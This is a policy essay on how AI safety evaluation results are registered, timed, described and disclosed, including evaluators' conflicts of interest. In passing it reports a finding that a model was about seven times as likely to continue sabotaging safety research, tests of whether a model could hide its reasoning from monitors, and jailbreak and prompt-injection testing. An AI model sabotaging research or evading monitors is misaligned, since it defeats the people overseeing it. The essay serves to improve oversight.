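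Open-access policies apply only once an article exists, so a researcher who gets a disappointing result and never writes it up has not broken them. These policies would also change little for AI safety evaluations, which developers and institutes mostly publish free on their own websites. NIH's condition for trials is the more useful model because its deadline runs from the end of the trial, whether or not anyone has written an article.

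No common rule of either kind covers AI safety research. Government institutes, foundations and developers each set the terms of their own grants, which can require, permit or restrict publication. Developers can attach tight restrictions to their payments, as OpenAI does for its outside assessors. Foundations may simply not interfere. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which funded the work of DeVito and colleagues, had no role in the analysis or in the decision to publish. Terms like these protect researchers who want to publish a finding, but don't require anyone to publish.

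An AI safety funder could copy the NIH condition by asking grantees to register each evaluation and publish the results within a set period, and withholding the last instalment of the grant until they do. This would help with outside research but would not cover most tests, which developers run and pay for themselves.

### Registering AI evaluations

DeVito and colleagues could calculate that 40.9% of trials reported on time because they had a list of the trials that were due. Nobody can do this for AI evaluations. When SemiAnalysis studied Chinese developers, it could count their models but not the tests the companies had run on them. A developer's frontier AI framework is the closest thing to registration. It describes the kinds of assessment the company plans to do, but doesn't list individual tests or their end dates.

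A register entry for an AI evaluation could be short, listing a code name for the model, the capability being tested, the main measure, the tester's name and an expected end date. For "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack described earlier, the main measure might be the number of complete takeovers in ten attempts, with 100 million tokens for each attempt. A tester who ran 30 attempts and reported the best ten would contradict the public entry.

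Registration would work less well for AI than for drugs, because AI tests are easier to repeat. A developer can run many automated tests overnight, see which ones the model passes and register only those the next morning, whereas a drug company can't secretly treat 500 patients and look at the results before registering a trial. Registration would be more informative for tests by outsiders, who often have access to a model for only a limited time and couldn't run as many practice tests first. For in-house tests, someone would have to check the registry entries against the company's computer logs.

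The trial rule suggests answers to some of the other objections. Red-teamers often find problems they weren't looking for, which no register can list in advance. The trial rule lets sponsors report unplanned findings as long as they label them as such. Developers also run routine tests on many snapshots of a model during training, and registering each one would make the important results hard to find. A register could exempt these tests, much as the trial rule exempts phase 1 trials, and cover only those that a company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release.

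Developers would also object that an entry could reveal an unreleased model to competitors. Device makers have a similar worry, and the rule generally keeps a new device's registration off the public site until the FDA approves or clears it. An AI register could keep an entry private until the model's release, but it would also need a final date for publishing the entry, or tests of models that were never released would stay secret permanently.

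### How long a year is in AI

A one-year delay in publishing results is tolerable for many drugs because the pill on sale a year later is the same one that patients took in the trial, but AI developers replace their models much faster.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, measure progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. They estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. Over a 12-month deadline, that would mean growth of about tenfold:

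2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

The best public models in the update can handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, the best models a year later would handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. By then, the late report would describe a model far behind the ones people were deciding whether to use.

Shorter deadlines greatly reduce the problem. On the same trend, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days and 1.2 in 30 days. A certified delay of the kind drug companies get would be far too long, because three years is ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth. That figure illustrates the mismatch in timescale and is not a forecast.

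METR's tasks may lead to overestimates of what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they are tidier than real work, and that the tasks AI can complete reliably inside companies are much shorter and are lengthening more slowly. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

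These success rates are far below what METR's 27 hours might suggest. But they also show fast growth. The agents did better in October on the longer tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). At that level of success, then, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. If that pace held for a year, it would more than triple:

2^(12 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.3

So a 12-month deadline looks too long for AI, even on the slower figures. Customers and regulators would usually get the results too late to inform their decisions. Late results would still have some value, because many people keep using older models, especially those whose weights they have downloaded, and researchers can use old results to check what a developer claimed at launch.

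### Comparing three deadlines

Legislators could require results before release, within a fixed period after release, or within a fixed period after each test ends. The table compares these options for Halyard, the imaginary company that releases a model on 1 March 2027. Halyard has four sets of results, one of them from a second model that it decides to shelve. The table uses 90 days as the fixed period and ignores any duty to update a report.

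| Test | Due before release | Due 90 days after release | Due 90 days after the test ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house weapons test, ends 20 January | 1 March | 30 May | 20 April |
| Outside evaluator's cyber test, ends 20 March | No deadline | 30 May | 18 June |
| Repeat of the weapons test with better methods, ends 15 July | No deadline | No deadline | 13 October |
| Test of the shelved model, ends 10 February | No deadline | No deadline | 11 May |

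A deadline **before release** is the only one of the three that guarantees customers any results on the day they can start using the model. It is also easy to enforce, because everyone can see when a model comes out. The three state laws take this approach.

However, it covers only the tests Halyard has finished by 1 March. If Halyard expects the cyber test to go badly, it can schedule the test for after the launch. It can also split the release into updates too small to need a report.

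The deadline might also encourage rushed testing. A company that has promised investors a March launch may cut a six-week test to two weeks, or give outside evaluators whatever days are left. Developers racing to launch as soon as their own safety process allows would feel this pressure without a publication rule. But the rule also requires time to write up the results, which comes out of the testing period if the launch date can't move. The EU code eases this by allowing a short delay for the full report. Under SB 53, a developer that tests for only two weeks still meets the deadline, and the law has not been in force long enough to show whether testing periods are shrinking.

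Waiting another 90 days after release would give Halyard time to include the outside evaluator's results and write a better report. Meanwhile, its customers would be using the model without the results. If METR's trend held, the best models' time horizons would grow by about 80% in those 90 days.

The FDA often approves a drug or device on condition that the manufacturer carries out further studies after it goes on sale. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (RAPS, 2026) describes research that found sponsors completed the studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had such conditions at approval, and published the vast majority of the results. Both can be true if manufacturers usually finish the studies but often finish late.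 If a drug stays on the market for 20 years, late results can still protect most of the patients who will ever take it. But an AI developer might replace its model before the report was due, and then argue that the report was no longer needed.

Only a deadline counted from the test covers all four of Halyard's tests. It also covers models a company uses internally, which can be its most capable. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic shows how much internal models can matter. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company studying how far AI was speeding up its research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in previous years.

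Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that an important part of the evidence was a set of test scores that included three internal models better than any the public had seen. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that counting recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. A deadline tied to release would not have applied to those models' scores. The public learned of them because Anthropic chose to invite METR in, but it still redacted the evidence that METR found most convincing.

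The drawback is that someone has to decide when an AI test has ended. In a drug trial, the sponsor says in advance what it will measure and when it expects to finish. An AI developer can keep adjusting and rerunning a test, and claim for months that the work is still in progress. Without a register, outsiders would not know the test existed. This deadline also gives developers the strongest reason to avoid testing.

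For the in-house weapons test, it would also let Halyard publish seven weeks after the launch. Legislators could prevent that delay by combining two of the rules, making results due at release or 90 days after the test ends, whichever comes first. Halyard would then have to publish results from the in-house weapons test by 1 March, the shelved model's test by 11 May, the outside evaluator's test by 18 June and the repeated weapons test by 13 October.

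Applying the combined rule to tests that finish before a launch would need only a small change to the state laws. Extending it to shelved and internal models would need much larger changes, including a register and a way to check it. Legislators could start with outside evaluators, who are less able to rehearse a test and have less reason to hide a bad result. They could also require a developer to list, on release day, any safety tests still under way and their expected finish dates. Halyard would then have to disclose on 1 March that a cyber test result was still to come, and customers would know to look for it.

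## Stating what was tested, by whom and on what terms

A result can be accurate and published on time but still mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had scored 59% on a test of virology laboratory skills, the same as an earlier model, o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that the easier format may have hidden the improvement. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but few readers would have known that it mattered, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report.

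### A standard for reporting results

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for describing such tests, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with scored answers, on chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria require a developer to report:

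- the danger the test relates to, the scores that would confirm it or rule it out, and an example question with an answer;
- the number and type of questions, how the testers wrote the grading rules, and who or what graded the answers;
- the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods testers used to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation);
- typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions;
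- how human experts did on the same test, or another comparison if that isn't feasible;
- the developer's overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it and whether the developer specified that in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute similarly holds that evaluators should state what they tested and how, and withhold only sensitive details such as datasets.

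STREAM grades only the report, so a developer can score well with a careful account of a poor test. More seriously, none of the 28 criteria requires a list of every test the developer ran, so a developer could leave out its bad results and still get full marks on the rest.

### How three system cards scored

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the system cards for o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards predate the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. Because some criteria are alternatives to each other, only 23 count. At least one card fully met eight of these and partly met another eight, but no card met the other seven. No card included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong.

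Individual tests did worse than those totals suggest. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google's only 5 of 19. Much of what was missing would have been easy to add. Google, for example, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, and a reader could see only that the new model was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the others. (On the virology test the experts had faced the harder format, which flatters the model.)

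The nonprofit Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' cards in a table and credited Google's with including human and expert baselines, but Reed and colleagues could not find any for these tests. The two groups may have read different versions of the card or counted different things as a baseline. Because a checklist leaves room for judgment, Reed and colleagues had two people score most of the tests separately and sent the assessments to the companies for comment.

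### Which model the testers had

A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing the model, so readers need to know which snapshot and which safeguards a result applies to.

Stating which model was tested was complicated for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic states that it tested the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. However, its red-teaming and its automated tests on known biological weapons used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. This was reasonable because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare the two versions but expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

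Outside testers worked with still other versions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested early snapshots for cyber capabilities and also tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Three security firms mostly attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, fitted with very similar safeguards. Two days after the release, Anthropic revised the system card because it had changed how another of Fable 5's safeguards worked.

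Last-minute changes can leave the released version without an outside check. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found a flaw in the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so readers had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Testing can also be difficult after release. Fable 5 passes some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

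### Effort, thresholds and uncertainty

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a 60-question test of the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a threshold, which is the score of a panel of experts when the most common answer to each question counts as theirs. But the model had refused many questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%:

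38 ÷ 60 ≈ 63%

(38 + 16) ÷ 60 = 90%

Astra therefore scores either well below or well above the experts on the same set of answers, depending on how it would have answered the 16 questions it avoided. OpenAI published both figures and used the higher one as a conservative upper limit. If it had published only the lower figure, readers would have mistaken Astra's caution for a lack of knowledge.

The card also fixes the problem with the virology test. OpenAI now uses SecureBio's harder format and reports that it had 322 questions, on which 36 experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's threshold is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. Astra scored 56%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct.

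Readers should also know when the developer chose its threshold. A company that picks one after seeing the results can put it just above the model's score. Even a threshold fixed in advance leaves some room for judgment. Astra passed three of OpenAI's four thresholds for helping novices with known biological threats, but two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution.

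The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published its guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, and why, before they run a test. If they adjust the prompts or the scoring along the way, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also check automated grading against human judgment on a sample of answers. Too little effort at elicitation leads to underestimating a model's capabilities, and tuning the method too closely to the test can lead to overestimating them.

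The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is for outside evaluators and covers only automated tests, which score each answer without direct human judgment. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents on long tasks, and the interpretation of results. STREAM's criteria don't cover red-teaming either. Yet much of the outside testing in recent system cards consists of red-teaming and long agent tasks, including simulated network attacks such as "The Last Ones".

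Those simulations are slow and expensive, so testers run them only a few times, and the uncertainty is large. Mythos 5 completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and the later Opus 5 in 8 of 10. If the attempts are independent, a standard formula for proportions (the Wilson interval) gives these 95% ranges for each model's true success rate:

6 of 10: 31% to 83%

8 of 10: 49% to 94%

The ranges overlap too much for these scores alone to show which model is better at the task. Readers can work this out for themselves if the report gives the number of attempts, but not if it gives only "60%" and "80%".

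### Unfavourable, faulty and abandoned tests

Developers publish some results that reflect badly on their models or methods. OpenAI replaced two biological design tests in the Astra card but reported their results one last time. It also keeps a dated change log, in which it disclosed that a misconfiguration had affected its published health scores. Anthropic discovered that its test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model had run on whatever processor was available. It reran the test on fixed hardware and published the old and new figures side by side. The speed-up for Claude Mythos Preview rose from 42 times to 61 times, so the original card had understated the model's ability.

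A result can appear in a system card and still be hard to find. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that Anthropic reported several safety regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Its main example is the AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research.

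The criticism is partly right. The card's summary omits that finding, although it does mention declines in how the model handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. But "seven times as likely" needs context. The testers started the model partway through a task, with steps towards sabotage already in the record, and measured how often it continued. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not treating the result as an active danger. Readers need both the finding and the set-up, and would have to look for them in a document of more than 300 pages.

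Simula also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because those results depend on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, but judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (test questions leaking into the training data).

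No reporting format can reveal a test that the developer never mentions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers published results for language models into a common layout, acknowledges that its cards will omit any results missing from its sources. Only the developer can list the tests it planned, finished and abandoned, and give its reasons. Without a public register, outsiders would still have to take that list on trust.

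### What "the extent to which" leaves out

California and Illinois require a large developer to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in its assessments of catastrophic risk. The California legislature's findings, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reprints in a collection of legal rules, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes the summary mandatory but does little to standardise it, so a developer could argue that "external experts tested the model before release" is enough.

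That sentence omits the testers' names, whether the developer paid them, how many days they had, which version they tested and who chose the tests. The omissions matter because "external testing" can mean very different things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes three purposes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outsiders may confirm the developer's own work, for instance by rerunning a test whose result was close to a threshold. They may test the same safety claim with their own methods. Or they may supply expertise or staff the developer lacks, which does much less to check the developer's conclusions. The forum describes what its members do but sets no standard for disclosing it. It notes that rerunning a test requires a near-identical model and full documentation, from the prompts to the scoring rules, and that assessors often struggle to get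 them.

Recent system cards go well beyond the legal minimum, though unevenly. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 names most of the outside testers and often gives the time they spent. The firm 10a Labs, for example, spent about 20 hours trying to get past the cyber safeguards and failed. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt one successful attack to the launch version of the safeguards. The card also identifies who chose the tests. The AI Security Institute tested "at their discretion", while Anthropic pointed the firms towards example tasks it wanted the safeguards to block. The card does not give the firms' payment terms.

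The card includes METR's own account of testing Mythos 5. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, using the same kind of connection customers use, and received a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and wrote that a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information. The excerpt does not give the dates of the testing, the number of days it took or any payment.

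One of the card's most reassuring results comes from a tester that Anthropic does not name. This "external partner" found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known ways of bypassing safeguards. The AI Security Institute devised a new bypass within a few hours and got answers to requests of this kind. The two findings are compatible, since known attacks are easier to block than new ones. The partner may have good reasons for staying anonymous, particularly if it works on national security, but readers can't judge its expertise or independence, so they should give its result less weight.

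In the Astra card, OpenAI names Gray Swan as the company that tested the model with 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material it was reading. The estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for its predecessor. OpenAI describes the version tested only as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint". It also includes a paragraph on the limitations of the AI Security Institute's tests of whether Astra could hide its reasoning from monitors. The institute had limited time, though OpenAI does not say how many days, and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent.

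The evidence on Google is older and more limited. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai ran their final biological and chemical safety tests on the version they released, but it has no such entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its table names the organisations that wrote Google's benchmarks but describes the people who led the open-ended tests only as domain experts. This evidence dates from mid-2025, and Google may have improved its reporting since.

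Testers can change from one version of a model to the next, so a developer should state who tested each version and mention any regular tester that did not. For example, the AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 but did not get access to its successor, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

A very short provenance statement can tell readers how much control the developer had. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 opens with a "note on independence", in which METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required the right to review and approve the text.

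### Grading the depth of an outside check

Few readers can tell from a list of access terms how much to trust a result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help them. The levels cover model testing as well as audits. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; customer-style access to several versions of a model, and some internal information | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
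| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, test logs, internal documents and staff | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
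| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an evaluator might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion would rely heavily on what the company had told the evaluator. At AAL-2, the evaluator could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-2 is also the lowest level at which the authors expect an outsider to detect a company selectively reporting favourable results.

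Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. By their definitions, METR's test of Mythos 5 would reach AAL-1 at most. METR's later 11-week study inside Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2.

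An assurance level describes how sure the evaluator is, not how safe the model is. An evaluator could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a developer that advertises an "AAL-2 assessment" without the findings tells readers little about the model.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose Halyard puts this in the transparency report for its imaginary release on 1 March 2027:

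> Leading external experts tested the model's cyber capabilities before release and found no cause for concern.

A complete entry for the same test might read:

> Pell Security tested whether the model could take over a simulated company network. Three testers worked from 8 to 19 February 2027. We chose the subject, and Pell designed the test and its scoring. We paid Pell a fixed fee that did not depend on the result. Pell used release candidate 2 as a customer would, but with its safeguards switched off, and had no access to its internals. We are releasing candidate 3, which had a further week of safety training. Nobody has repeated the test on candidate 3. On 5 February we decided that a success rate above 20% would require extra safeguards. The model succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts (15%; 95% confidence interval 7% to 29%), with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Pell expects that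 a higher limit would raise the score. Two professional testers completed the same task in 14 and 19 hours. Pell abandoned a second test, on a simulated power plant, after three failed attempts because of a software fault. Pell may publish its own report, from which we can remove only security-sensitive details.

The longer version is much less reassuring. The model scored below the 20% threshold, but its true success rate may well be above it. Halyard is also releasing a version that Pell never tested, and the abandoned test provides no evidence either way about power plants. Pell did not find that there was "no cause for concern"; that was Halyard's interpretation.

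A regulator can also use the entry to decide what to ask for. At the same 15% success rate, Pell would need about 250 attempts to bring the top of the range below 20%, and it should make them on candidate 3.

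## Disclosing who paid and other conflicts of interest

In the rewritten entry, Halyard states that it paid Pell Security a fixed fee that did not depend on the result. Readers would find this less reassuring if they learned that Pell gets 40% of its income from Halyard. Pell could lose that income by upsetting Halyard, even though the fee for this test was fixed.

A conflict of interest is a tie that could plausibly influence how someone runs or reports a test. Evaluators with conflicts often report honestly, but readers can rarely repeat an evaluation themselves, so they need to know what might have influenced it.

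### Ties that can influence a result

| Tie to the developer | How it could affect a result |
|---|---|
| Fee for the test | The evaluator may accept a narrow scope or soften a finding to win the next contract |
| Other paid work | A firm may protect a consulting contract worth far more than the test |
| Free model use or computing | The evaluator's other research may come to depend on it |
| Shares or share options | A bad result could reduce the tester's own savings |
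| Donors with a stake in the developer | The evaluator may avoid embarrassing a donor, even if the donor never asks |
| Past employment | Testers may trust former colleagues too readily, or end up checking their own earlier work |
| Hopes of a job | Testers may avoid offending a future employer |
| Need for future access | The developer may not invite a critical evaluator back |

Some of these ties are hard to avoid. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that some people qualified to assess models will come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares straight away.

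A conflict of interest can also lead a tester to make a model look worse than it is. A tester with shares in a competitor gains if the model does badly, and a nonprofit whose donors fear AI may raise more money after an alarming result. A good disclosure covers these conflicts too.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators at least flag any potential conflicts of interest. The reporting template *Audit Cards* (2025) also asks about pay, incentives and how the evaluator got the job. The selection process matters because a developer that knows the field can pick a lenient tester, whose honest opinion will then suit the developer.

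### Where evaluators get their money

METR gets most of its income from donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

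But METR does accept a significant number of free tokens from developers. METR's head, Beth Barnes, has written that several companies give it free access for research even when it isn't evaluating a model for them. A developer that fell out with METR could make some of METR's research more expensive or impossible by withdrawing this access, though it couldn't stop METR from paying its staff.

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the design of the exercise and some decisions along the way. METR let companies drop out silently before they approved the use of their information. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

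METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But readers can't tell whether METR would also have left out a weak claim that was flattering. They are aware of this problem only because METR was unusually open about its position.

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, has a more mixed income. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, with the amounts for all but one. The foundation Coefficient Giving has provided about $47.8 million of the roughly $50.1 million in listed amounts since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026:

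47.8 ÷ 50.1 ≈ 95%

Epoch also works for the companies whose models it measures. Its list of collaborations and consultations includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, several projects for OpenAI and a small pilot for Anthropic. Epoch does not list the amounts it was paid, so readers cannot tell how much it depends on OpenAI, as they can for its largest donor. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants would, and puts any profit back into its work. It also invests some of its funds in shares of semiconductor and AI companies, which it does not name, reasoning that gains would give it more money when its work matters most.

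Donors to evaluators can also have a financial stake in the companies being evaluated. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025. Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which supports both Epoch and METR. Neither evaluator's donor list includes what the donors own. This tie is much weaker than a fee because none of these donors needs a particular test result, but someone comparing Anthropic with its rivals might still want to know about it.

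SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, takes money from companies to cover its costs for some assessments but not others. It states in every public report whether it did so, which lets readers see how that particular test was funded. A general list of donors wouldn't show this. SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses other relevant conflicts of interest. These rules build on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

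### FrontierMath and a late disclosure

With FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI learned that late disclosure can do harm. FrontierMath measures capability rather than safety, but the same thing could happen with a benchmark on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems, when earlier models had solved under 2%. Shortly before that announcement, Epoch received permission to name OpenAI as a funder. It updated its paper but still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

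After complaints in January 2025, Epoch AI published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which reports that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement, but it did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying. Many of them hadn't known.

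A developer with the answers could train a model on them, or try several versions and announce the one that scored best. Epoch's staff said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no good evidence that it broke the promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. The model, the computing power and the set of problems all differed from those behind the December announcement, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated. If readers had known about the arrangement in December, they could have treated the 25% as provisional until Epoch ran its own test.

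Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. The 50 withheld solutions also allow a check. If a model does much better on problems whose answers the developer has seen, something may be wrong.

That check can detect only a large difference. If a model solves 25% of the 50 problems, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

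1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 12 percentage points

OpenAI later commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, and Epoch kept 20 of them private, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. That is a larger share of the benchmark (40%, compared with 17%) but fewer problems, so the margin of error at the same success rate grows to about 19 points. Readers therefore need to know how many problems were withheld, as well as that some were.

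### Evidence from drugs, factories and coin jars

Nobody has run a large study of how funding affects AI safety evaluations. Three bodies of research from other fields suggest what to expect.

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different funders. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

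The usual quality checks didn't explain the difference, because sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them and slightly better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A sponsor can still get a flattering result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. An AI developer can likewise make its new model look safe by comparing it only with a more dangerous one.

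Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. This is a good reason to read the scores in a system card before the summary. But their evidence is observational, and companies may sponsor more trials of products they already expect to succeed.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) gives stronger evidence about cause, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. The auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air. Independent teams sent by the researchers measured again and found that 59% did.

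The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under a new auditing system. They assigned each one a random auditor, whom they paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

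Many auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing dishonest people with honest ones can't explain the improvement. But the researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much central payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's ability to help with an attack. An AI evaluation scheme that copied only central payment might work much less well.

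Disclosure alone may even make things worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, gave them advice.

Advisers who earned more when the estimator was accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high suggested $20.16 if the estimator didn't know about this incentive, and $24.16 if the estimator did. Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them with worse estimates. Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. They may also have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

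Unlike students advising a stranger once, professional evaluators have reputations to protect and some expert readers. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) describes later experiments in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down. Disclosure seems most useful when evaluators know before the test that it will be required, while they can still refuse a conflict.

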